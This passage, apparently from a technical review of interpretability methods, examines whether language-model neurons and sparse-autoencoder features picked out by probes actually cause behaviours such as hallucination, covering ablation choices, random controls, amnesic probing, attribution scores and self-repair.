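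The significance test also makes the wrong comparison. McNemar's test compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. Cavus and colleagues used it to compare the silenced model with the unchanged one (p < 0.001 in Gemma and 0.026 in MedGemma), not with the model in which they intervened on random neurons. In Gemma, the random neurons account for 1.4 points of the 2.4-point change in accuracy. The remaining point is five questions in 500, and they report no test of it. In MedGemma, the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, an effect twice as large as that of the selected neurons.

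There are two ways to defend the idea that these neurons promote false answers. First, Cavus and colleagues silenced every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled only those with positive weights. If some of the nine had negative weights, they were more active on correct answers, and silencing them could have cancelled a benefit from silencing the rest. Second, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect. A model that replaced some invented answers with "I don't know" would give fewer false answers but be no more accurate, and if it also refused some questions it used to get right, its accuracy would fall. Separate counts of false answers and refusals would show whether this happened, but the published results give only accuracy.

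For trivia, Cavus and colleagues silenced a set of nine neurons but ran the correlation, resampling and ranking checks on a set of ten from a separate run, so it is also uncertain how far the checks apply to the silenced neurons. They did not test whether silencing the neurons harms the model's other abilities, and they name that test as the most important next step.

Vankadaru and colleagues made the missing comparison with random neurons, on 16 combinations of model and dataset. Intervening on the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and none of the 16 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the datasets had fewer than 50 false answers in the test set, too few to detect a modest effect. Larger changes to the activations did not make the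 model more accurate either.

Cavus and colleagues say that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claims. They think that the neurons predict false answers and have a causal effect as a group, but that other neurons could do the same, and that the probe picks out a few neurons from a larger correlated set. There is good evidence that the neurons predict false answers and that others can substitute for them. The evidence for a causal effect on false answers is weak in their own experiment, and the two studies that tested for one against random controls didn't find it.

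### Stable selections that are not causal

One response to unstable lists is to keep only the neurons that recur. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) developed this into a general method in *Stability Selection*. The method repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps each variable that is selected in more than a set fraction of the runs. They tested it on measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples, after shuffling the values of all but six genes so that only those six could be related to the outcome. The lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. With repeated selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly from the rest.

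The method is good at removing variables that are related to the outcome only by chance, but neuron B in the six-neuron example is not one of these. B predicts the output better than any one of the five causes, so a search for one neuron would return B in almost every sample of 2,000 prompts, with an overlap of 1.0 between runs. A search for two neurons would return B and whichever cause did best in that sample. With fresh prompts each time, B would appear in every list and each cause in about one list in five, so a cutoff of 60% would keep B and discard all five causes.

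Most of the other checks would not expose B either. B would be selected again in every dataset in which it tracks the shared signal. Its correlation with each of the five causes is 0.704, just high enough to trigger a warning, but a selected cause would trigger the same warning because of its correlation with B. The L2 ranking depends on the strength of the penalty. If all six neurons are scaled to equal variance, B ranks last under a weak penalty and first under a strong one. Only the intervention would show that B is not a cause, because silencing B changes nothing.

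Meinshausen and Bühlmann do give a guarantee against false selections. If each run selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average and the cutoff is $\pi$, the expected number of irrelevant variables in the final list is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

With one selection from six neurons and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 0.21. Yet the search picks B every time, so the list would always contain B, which is irrelevant in the regression on all six. The guarantee fails because it assumes that the selection does no worse than random guessing, which would pick a real cause five times in six. Whether B counts as irrelevant also depends on which variables are recorded. If the table left out the five causes, B would have a nonzero coefficient and count as a correct selection.

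Counting groups of similar variables avoids the split vote. Faletto and Bien count a group as selected whenever a run picks any of its members, then combine the members into a weighted average. In one version, the weights depend on how often each member was selected. This suits their goal of prediction. For the six neurons, the group would contain all the causes, but most of the weight would go to B.

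In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied stability selection to neurons that predict errors in the references a language model writes from memory. They combined L1 with a small L2 penalty, used 20 half-size samples and a 60% cutoff, and kept between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. No neuron passed the cutoff after they shuffled the labels, which shows that the associations are real. B would pass this test too, because shuffling destroys its correlation with the output.

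Chen and colleagues say that association does not imply causation, and they then silenced the neurons. Correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8%, and correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Silencing the same number of random neurons cut correct titles to 59.9%, a surprisingly large drop when only about one neuron in 8,000 was silenced. Each condition had only about 100 references, so one reference changes a result by about a percentage point. Across the five parts of a reference, the advantage of silencing the selected neurons over random ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Journal or conference names were correct 35.1% of the time with the 51 stable neurons silenced, 35.2% with random neurons silenced, and 41.2% in the unchanged model.

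## Intervening on the selected features

Silencing neuron B settles at once that it is not a cause, but real networks seldom give such a clear answer. Almost any alteration changes the output a little, and a researcher who tries enough neurons, strengths and measures will eventually find a large change. A convincing test therefore has several steps:

1. Fix the behaviour, the measure and the prompts before altering anything.
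2. Choose an intervention that matches the claim.
3. Apply the same intervention to control units.
4. Check that the output is still well formed.
5. Run the test on prompts that played no part in the selection.

### What to measure

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the exact quantity and kind of intervention that a causal claim is about. For example, the claim "these neurons cause hallucination" might become "setting these 20 neurons to their average activations lowers the share of false answers to trivia questions".

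The measure must also be able to change when the intervention has an effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example using GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens). The model is right 99.5% of the time when copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and never right on simple addition. Accuracy on addition can't fall, and on copying the model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore measures the log-probability of the correct answer, which registers changes in both cases.

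Log-probability can detect small effects, but it measures the behaviour only indirectly. If the claim is about false answers, the researcher should also count false answers and, separately, refusals.

### What to do to the activation

The main interventions support different claims:

| Intervention | New activation | What an effect shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The output depends on this unit's contribution | Zero may be far from the unit's usual values |
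| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of prompts | The unit's variation between prompts matters | Misses a constant contribution |
| Patching | Its value on another prompt | The difference between the two prompts at this unit matters | Depends on the choice of the other prompt |
| Scaling | A multiple of its own value | More or less of the unit changes the behaviour | Does nothing where the unit is inactive |
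| Steering | Its value plus a chosen amount | Pushing in this direction can produce the behaviour | The model may not normally use the unit this way |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a network component, and then repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

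Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the output. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 on average. Setting it to 5 leaves the average output unchanged and shifts individual outputs by about 0.2 in either direction. A probe can only use variation between prompts, so mean ablation or patching is a closer test of its result than zeroing the activation. But the researcher has to measure the change on each prompt, because the changes may average out to zero even when the neuron affects the output.

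A more elaborate method, used in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), replaces the activation with a fitted constant, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes as the constant that least harms the model's performance. If zero and mean ablation give different results for a neuron, the claim should specify which one had the effect.

An intervention can easily alter the wrong component. GPT-2 combines the outputs of all the heads in a layer before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found existing code that estimated each head's effect by zeroing a slice of this combined output, but every slice contains contributions from all the heads. The resulting estimates for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct effects (r = 0.057), and none of the five heads ranked most important by the code were among the correct top five.

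The same mistake is possible with neurons, because the layer also mixes their activations into its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundredth as many units to account for a behaviour when they used the activations instead of the coordinates of the mixed output.

### Which controls to run

The simplest control is to apply the same intervention to the same number of random units from the same layers. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. Silencing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412.

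That shows that silencing these heads affects copying, but not that the effect is specific to copying. Silencing them also worsened performance on addition by about 0.27. The difference between the two tasks was only marginally larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may matter for most things the model does.

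Random units can be too easy a comparison, because a random neuron may be nearly inactive on the test prompts, and silencing it then does nothing. A second control therefore uses units with similar activations to the selected ones. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) does this for directions in activation space by drawing random directions whose variance is within 20% of the tested direction's.

The third control is to alter the unselected neurons that correlate with the selected ones, and it is the most informative control for a predictive selection. In the six-neuron example, silencing B doesn't change the output, while silencing its correlate A1 typically shifts it by 0.28, about a quarter of the output's standard deviation. If the correlates have a larger effect than the selected neurons, the selected neurons are stand-ins for them. If the effects are equal, the selected neurons may be causes,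 but no more so than their correlates.

A control can also disqualify an experiment. *Prune to Probe* (2026) rejects any case where random interventions change the measure substantially, even if intervening on the selected units changes it much more, because the model is then sensitive to disturbance in general. Chen and colleagues' experiment on fake citations would probably fail this test, because silencing random neurons did so much damage.

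At the other extreme, a random intervention that changes nothing is a poor control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction from all 80 layers of a model and counted how many of 50 answers derailed. The count fell from 21 to 9 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction preserved the behaviour but changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one half and 44 in the other, so the control did disturb the model.

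### Well-formed output and fresh prompts

An intervention that makes a model produce gibberish will also stop it from giving false answers. If the model has to reply "True" or "False", the researcher can check for this by counting how many replies are still one of those words. For longer texts, Arad and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model. A model that passes such a check may still have lost other abilities, which need separate tests.

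Interventions should be tested on fresh prompts because the units with the largest effects on one set of prompts rank highest partly by chance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) selects its neurons on a single wording of each question and freezes the list before testing it on rephrasings and other questions. Every other choice that affects the result, including the number of neurons and the strength of the intervention, should also be fixed before testing on the fresh prompts.

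### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing is the best-known early attempt to turn probing into a causal test. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Amnesic Probing* whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, uses grammatical information that a probe can find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

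Before any removal, its accuracy was high, at 94%, because the model's input included the word in question. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
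| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about where phrases start and end did no harm, even though a probe could find it with about 84% accuracy. Part of speech was about as easy to find, but removing it did great harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

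Elazar and colleagues list grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, but their random control limits this conclusion. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage. When they repeated the experiment with the word hidden, accuracy fell to 4.67% in both cases.

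They also worried that removing a property might remove correlated information too. To check, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored word prediction for every property except grammatical relations.

As a shortcut, many later studies remove only the first probe's direction. Jiang shows that this usually removes no information. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, a new probe did as well after the removal as the old one had before it (0.988 and 0.987 in one case). This would happen, for example, if a network stored the same value in two places and the probe used the first, because deleting the first would leave a perfect copy in the second.

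The number of directions removed can reverse the conclusion. In one pretrained model, removing a single direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, which would suggest that the model doesn't use the information. Removing every direction that a linear probe could use eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. Even that procedure may miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

Jiang's warning applies more to claims about information than to claims about particular neurons. If silencing nine neurons doesn't change the behaviour, those nine as a group don't cause it, at least under that intervention. The model may still use the information they represent, because other neurons may represent it too. Refitting the probe without the nine shows whether they do.

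### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between what a probe uses and what a model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true, and recorded the layer 20 activations at the last token before the answer. Their probe is a single direction that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 learned features to break that direction down.

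The features were ranked in two ways. The probe ranking uses the alignment between a feature's direction and the probe's, regardless of how active the feature is. The gradient ranking uses how fast the model's preference for answering "True" over "False" changes as the feature's activation changes. The two top-100 lists share 12 features. For lists of 16 to 200 features, the overlap is between 11% and 14%, which is well above chance but small.

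Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. They call features near the top of both rankings "shared". Ablating a group of 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating a group of 54 flipped 27%. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Every reply remained a valid "True" or "False". But the probe-only features moved the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones did.

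When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features still flipped more answers than probe-only features, but the gap was much smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5% rather than 27% against 6%.

The random baseline is also weak. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt, so subtracting 16 random ones usually subtracts almost nothing. Subtracting the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped fewer answers than subtracting the shared ones, even though they made up more of the residual stream's length (13.9% versus 5.7%). This is better evidence that the flips don't come merely from disturbing the residual stream.

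The shared set has an advantage in this test because it was chosen partly by gradient, which estimates influence on the same answer that the test measures. That can't fully explain its results, though, because the top features by gradient alone did badly. The next table compares five ways of choosing 16 features, with results averaged over five runs.

| Features chosen by | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
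|---|---|---|
| Fit to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

A feature with a large gradient may rarely be active, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Alignment with the probe has the same weakness.

The most successful method takes activation into account. It gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and fits the weights, with an L1 penalty, so that the weighted contributions reproduce the probe's output. This is very close to predictive projection with the probe as the reference model. The group selected by this method shares only three features with the 16 most aligned ones. Ablating the group had nearly the same effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers.

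So the experiment doesn't show that selection by prediction picks the wrong features. Tiwari and colleagues themselves blame the use of alignment without activation. The method probably worked because the probe's direction was itself a cause of the answers, and a small group of features that approximates the probe well has a similar effect. Had the direction been inert, like neuron B, the method would have selected features that approximate an inert direction. Only the ablation of the whole direction shows that it wasn't inert.

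In one test, the ablation flipped 90 answers, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistency as a mark of causal features, but the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. If both answers had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have gone from "True" to "False". The ablation also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%, so the features affect the tendency to answer "True" rather than truthfulness.

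The share of flipped answers also depended on group size. It rose to 31% with 96 shared features and then fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A researcher who picks the group size after seeing these results can report almost any number in that range.

These results come from one task, one layer, one model and one dictionary of features. A second attempt, on a probe for code that cheats its tests, failed because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original activations. Before intervening on learned features, researchers should check that the features contain the signal.

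### Features that respond and features that produce

A feature's label can be wrong even when its effect is real. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the 100 most distinctive features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated a feature into text that contained no reasoning, rather than altering the feature itself.

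Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. This range is somewhat generous because it includes small effects and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the main results, 23% to 66% showed a large effect.

For 248 of the features that passed, Ma and colleagues had a language model try to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a handful of exceptions, so a feature that tracks reasoning most of the time could fail. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that many features together represent reasoning.

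Their explanation resembles the case of neuron B. An L1 penalty can keep a correlate concentrated in one direction while removing most of a signal spread over many. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with a strength of 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself also has a total strength of 1, but it varies so much that it is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 in each. If the L1 penalty lowers every value by 0.25 and sets smaller ones to zero, the cue keeps 0.75. The reasoning directions exceed 0.25 only about 1% of the time, so nearly all of the reasoning disappears.

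These tests show what activates a feature but not what it does. Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, respectively. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but the first two drops are large. Without a comparison to random features amplified to the same degree, we can't tell whether the drops reflect an effect on reasoning or general damage to the model.

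Arad and colleagues' input score measures the first, and their output score measures the second. Even the few features that score high on both can mislead. Intervening on one that responds to "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "contact".

To test the output score, researchers steered the model with each feature on 50 sentence openings and counted how often the feature's 20 associated tokens appeared. Dropping the features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of them, raised the average count, initially between 0.5 and 0.6, by about 0.4. Dropping the same number at random made no significant difference. This test favored the output score, because the score also comes from an intervention and involves the same 20 tokens.

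A separate benchmark scores steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published scores for such features. Their own rerun without filtering already scored higher than the published results, at 0.293 for layer 20 and 0.387 for layer 31. The best filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, so filtering itself accounts for a gain of 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

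### Selection by attribution

The output score requires a separate run for each feature. Attribution estimates the effects of all neurons at once, using one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use the score

$$a_j(x) = \left| h_j(x)\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial h_j(x)} \right|,$$

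where $h_j(x)$ is neuron $j$'s activation on prompt $x$ and $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. The second factor is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with the activation. If the activation is 3 and the rate is 0.2, the score is 0.6, which estimates the change from setting the neuron to zero. The estimate is exact if the rest of the network is linear and can be far off if it isn't.

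Neuron B would get an attribution score of zero, however well it predicts the output. The main difference from selection by prediction is that attribution uses the network's own connections as well as recorded activations, while a probe uses only the activations.

Shilov and colleagues applied the score to Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts. They grouped neurons that often scored high together into communities of at most 128, then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community counts as explaining a layer's contribution to a prediction if it passes three tests:

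1. Silencing the community changes the next-token probabilities substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Silencing all the other feedforward neurons in the same layers barely changes them (at most 0.2).
3. Silencing the community and those other neurons together changes them substantially, so the layers matter in the first place.

None of the three tests intervenes on the 17 neurons that score high on a large share of all prompts, except any that belong to the community.

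One community, six neurons in six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", silencing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while silencing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, silencing the six changed the model's top choice from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping the six and four of the always-active neurons, and silencing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

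Such results apply to the group as a whole. On prompts where the community passed the tests, removing any one of its six neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* deals with this by ablating all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. Half of the 12 are chosen by measured effects and half by estimated effects, so that neurons with weak effects on their own can still be included.

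Shilov and colleagues also compared ways of scoring neurons, using the same tests on about 850,000 prompts. Communities based on activation and gradient together explained at least one layer's contribution on 9.9% of the prompts, compared with 6.3% for gradient alone and about 2.7% for activation alone. Shuffling neurons between communities gave 2.9%, so activation alone was no better than chance. This agrees with the weak results for gradients in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The experiment by Shilov and colleagues isn't a direct comparison with probes, because activation size is a much cruder guide than a fitted prediction.

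Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in the same model, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 other pairs. They ablated neurons by setting them to their average values, and measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost the whole difference when all the others were ablated, and ablating those 200 removed almost all of it. They scored the neurons with a modified gradient that treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear. The standard method they compared it with needed more neurons.

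In a second study, on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they sorted 23 high-scoring neurons into six groups by apparent role. Altering five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, led the model to name the capital of a different state. Altering a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. They had picked the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, so the sample is not typical of the 257 that scored high on that prompt.

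Both studies have limits that matter for other behaviours. Arora and colleagues tested agreement on sentences built from templates, and they acknowledge that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shilov and colleagues intervene only at the last token of the prompt, so they miss computations spread over several tokens. Their communities explain only about 10% of prompts, and many of those involve common phrases or grammar. They caution that failing to find a community doesn't show that a behaviour lacks one.

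Attribution also needs a number that the network computes, and the network computes none for whether a trivia answer is false. A researcher could attribute the probability of the wrong name the model gave, but this would find neurons that promote that name, which they might also do when the name is correct. For behaviours defined by outside facts, a probe trained on labels is still a reasonable way to find candidates. Attribution can then remove those with no apparent route to the output before researchers run the interventions, which take more compute.

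## Why an intervention can still mislead

The standard controls catch edits that merely disturb the network, but they can miss other mistakes. An ablation can make a component look unimportant because other components compensate for its loss. An edit can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, or by removing more than the researcher intended.

### When other components make up for the loss

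Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured it on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top token (the token's score before conversion to a probability), with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and later layers are recomputed.

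On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though damage to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

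Two invented networks show what such a result can mean. In both, neuron M adds 1 to the output. One network also has a backup neuron, R, which adds 1 only when M is inactive. The other has a counterweight, K, which always adds −0.7 times M's activation.

| Intervention | Output with backup R | Output with counterweight K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 |
| Silence M | 1 | 0 |
| Silence the other neuron | 1 | 1 |
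| Silence both | 0 | 0 |
| Silence M and hold the other at its normal value | 0 | −0.7 |

With the backup, silencing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests one neuron at a time would call both correlates. But M supplies the whole output in the normal run, as the researcher could find by silencing both neurons, or by silencing M while holding R at its normal value of 0. By the definition of a cause used so far, M and R together are a cause here, but M alone is not. The claim that M supplies the output in the normal run is separate, and only a test that blocks the backup supports it.

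With the counterweight, silencing M lowers the output by 0.3, although M's direct effect is 1. The 0.3 is M's actual net effect, not a false negative, because K cancels 70% of M's contribution in every run. We can distinguish the two cases by silencing only the other neuron. The output stays the same if that neuron is a backup and rises by 0.7 if it is a counterweight.

### Backups and counterweights in real models

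The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the margin between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

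Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Attribution scores from the intact network, like those in the previous section, therefore can't reliably find it. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The AUROC was only 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular. Holding the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs while the main heads were missing sharply reduced the margin, as expected from the two-neuron example.

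Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair comes from counterweights. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They set these neurons to a range of strengths, on a scale where +1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between.

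A backup that switches on should start to contribute only when the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 changed roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights among other units may differ.

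Of the ten heads that could be tested on the GPT-2 name task, seven were counterweights, which fits poorly with the idea of dormant backups. But both processes may be real. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small open model. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying stopped doing so.

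Layers also commonly oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, some layers began to push in its direction. Counterweights would produce these responses, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to removal may have another source.

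Some apparent repair involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. If a head pushes the stream in the same direction as other components, removing the head shortens the stream, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change for a head with nothing but this division after it:

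$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

The final normalization divides by $S$ before the ablation and by $S'$ after it, so removing a head also multiplies the rest of the logit by $S/S'$. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, and the head appears to have opposed the right answer when it actually supported it. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they set a last-layer head to zero.

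Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair on ordinary text to this rescaling, whereas Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked. Rushing and Nanda also found that the amount of repair varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original effect. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

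A large direct effect combined with a small total effect is a sign of compensation. Most of the hallucination neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B also have close substitutes, so the small effect of silencing nine of them might reflect compensation. Silencing the nine together with their substitutes would test this, with random sets of the same size as a control. If the rate of false answers still didn't change, it would be much more reasonable to call the neurons correlates.

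### Edits outside the normal range

Silencing larger sets of neurons reduces the risk of a false negative, but it also moves the network further from any state it normally enters. Even silencing one neuron can do this. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, so each value is 1 away from the midpoint of 4. Setting the activation to zero puts it 4 away from the midpoint, four times as far as either normal value.

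On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, the ablation moves the true statement from +1 to −4. This replaces the signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of just removing it. The ablation also makes the false statement's existing signal four times as strong. Setting the neuron to 4 would remove the difference between the two statements. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond −1, so they claim a linear response only within the natural range.

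Steering often goes much further. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective steering required activations up to ten times a feature's highest observed value. They suggest that a small push fails because the next layer corrects it. They found that this correction starts to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than doubled, but they didn't test the explanation on steering itself. If this explanation is right, steering works only at strengths where the network no longer responds normally.

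A researcher can check whether an intervention's effect depends on unusual activations by varying the strength of the edit and marking the range of activations that occur on real prompts. An effect that appears only outside that range shows that the feature can change the behaviour, but not that it normally does.

An intervention can mislead even when it keeps each activation within its normal range, because the combination of values can still be unnatural. Suppose neurons U and V always have equal activations, and U adds its activation to the output while V subtracts its own. Together they contribute nothing on any prompt. If both activations are 3 and a researcher sets only U to 5, an ordinary value for U, the output rises by 2. U is a cause by the definition used here, but in a normal run V would cancel this change. The effect disappears if the researcher sets both neurons to their values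 from the other prompt.

Tiwari and colleagues also compared next-token probabilities before and after ablating the features behind a truth probe. The average divergence for the 16 shared features was 0.11, somewhat more than the 0.074 between a 69% and a 50% prediction in the earlier example. This is reasonable evidence that the ablation left the model broadly intact, but it can't show that the altered activations resemble natural ones, since a small change in an unusual direction can also have a small effect on the output.

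### Removing too much or too little

An edit aimed at one feature can also weaken other features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, and a later neuron measures how much of the second feature the stream contains. Removing the first direction from the stream reduces the second feature's contribution to that measurement by 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so if the output then changes, either feature could be responsible.

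*Decodability is Not Causality* credits Canby and colleagues with the point that such interventions must be both complete and selective. A complete intervention removes all information about the target property, and a selective one leaves unrelated information alone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu write that Canby and colleagues (2024) treat these as competing demands.

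When two properties are correlated, removing all information about one conflicts with preserving the other. Suppose half of a set of questions are about obscure subjects, and a model gets 80% of those wrong but only 20% of the others. A probe that detects only obscurity then predicts whether an answer is wrong with 80% accuracy. To remove all information about whether an answer is wrong, a researcher has to remove obscurity too, because preserving it leaves much of that information in place.

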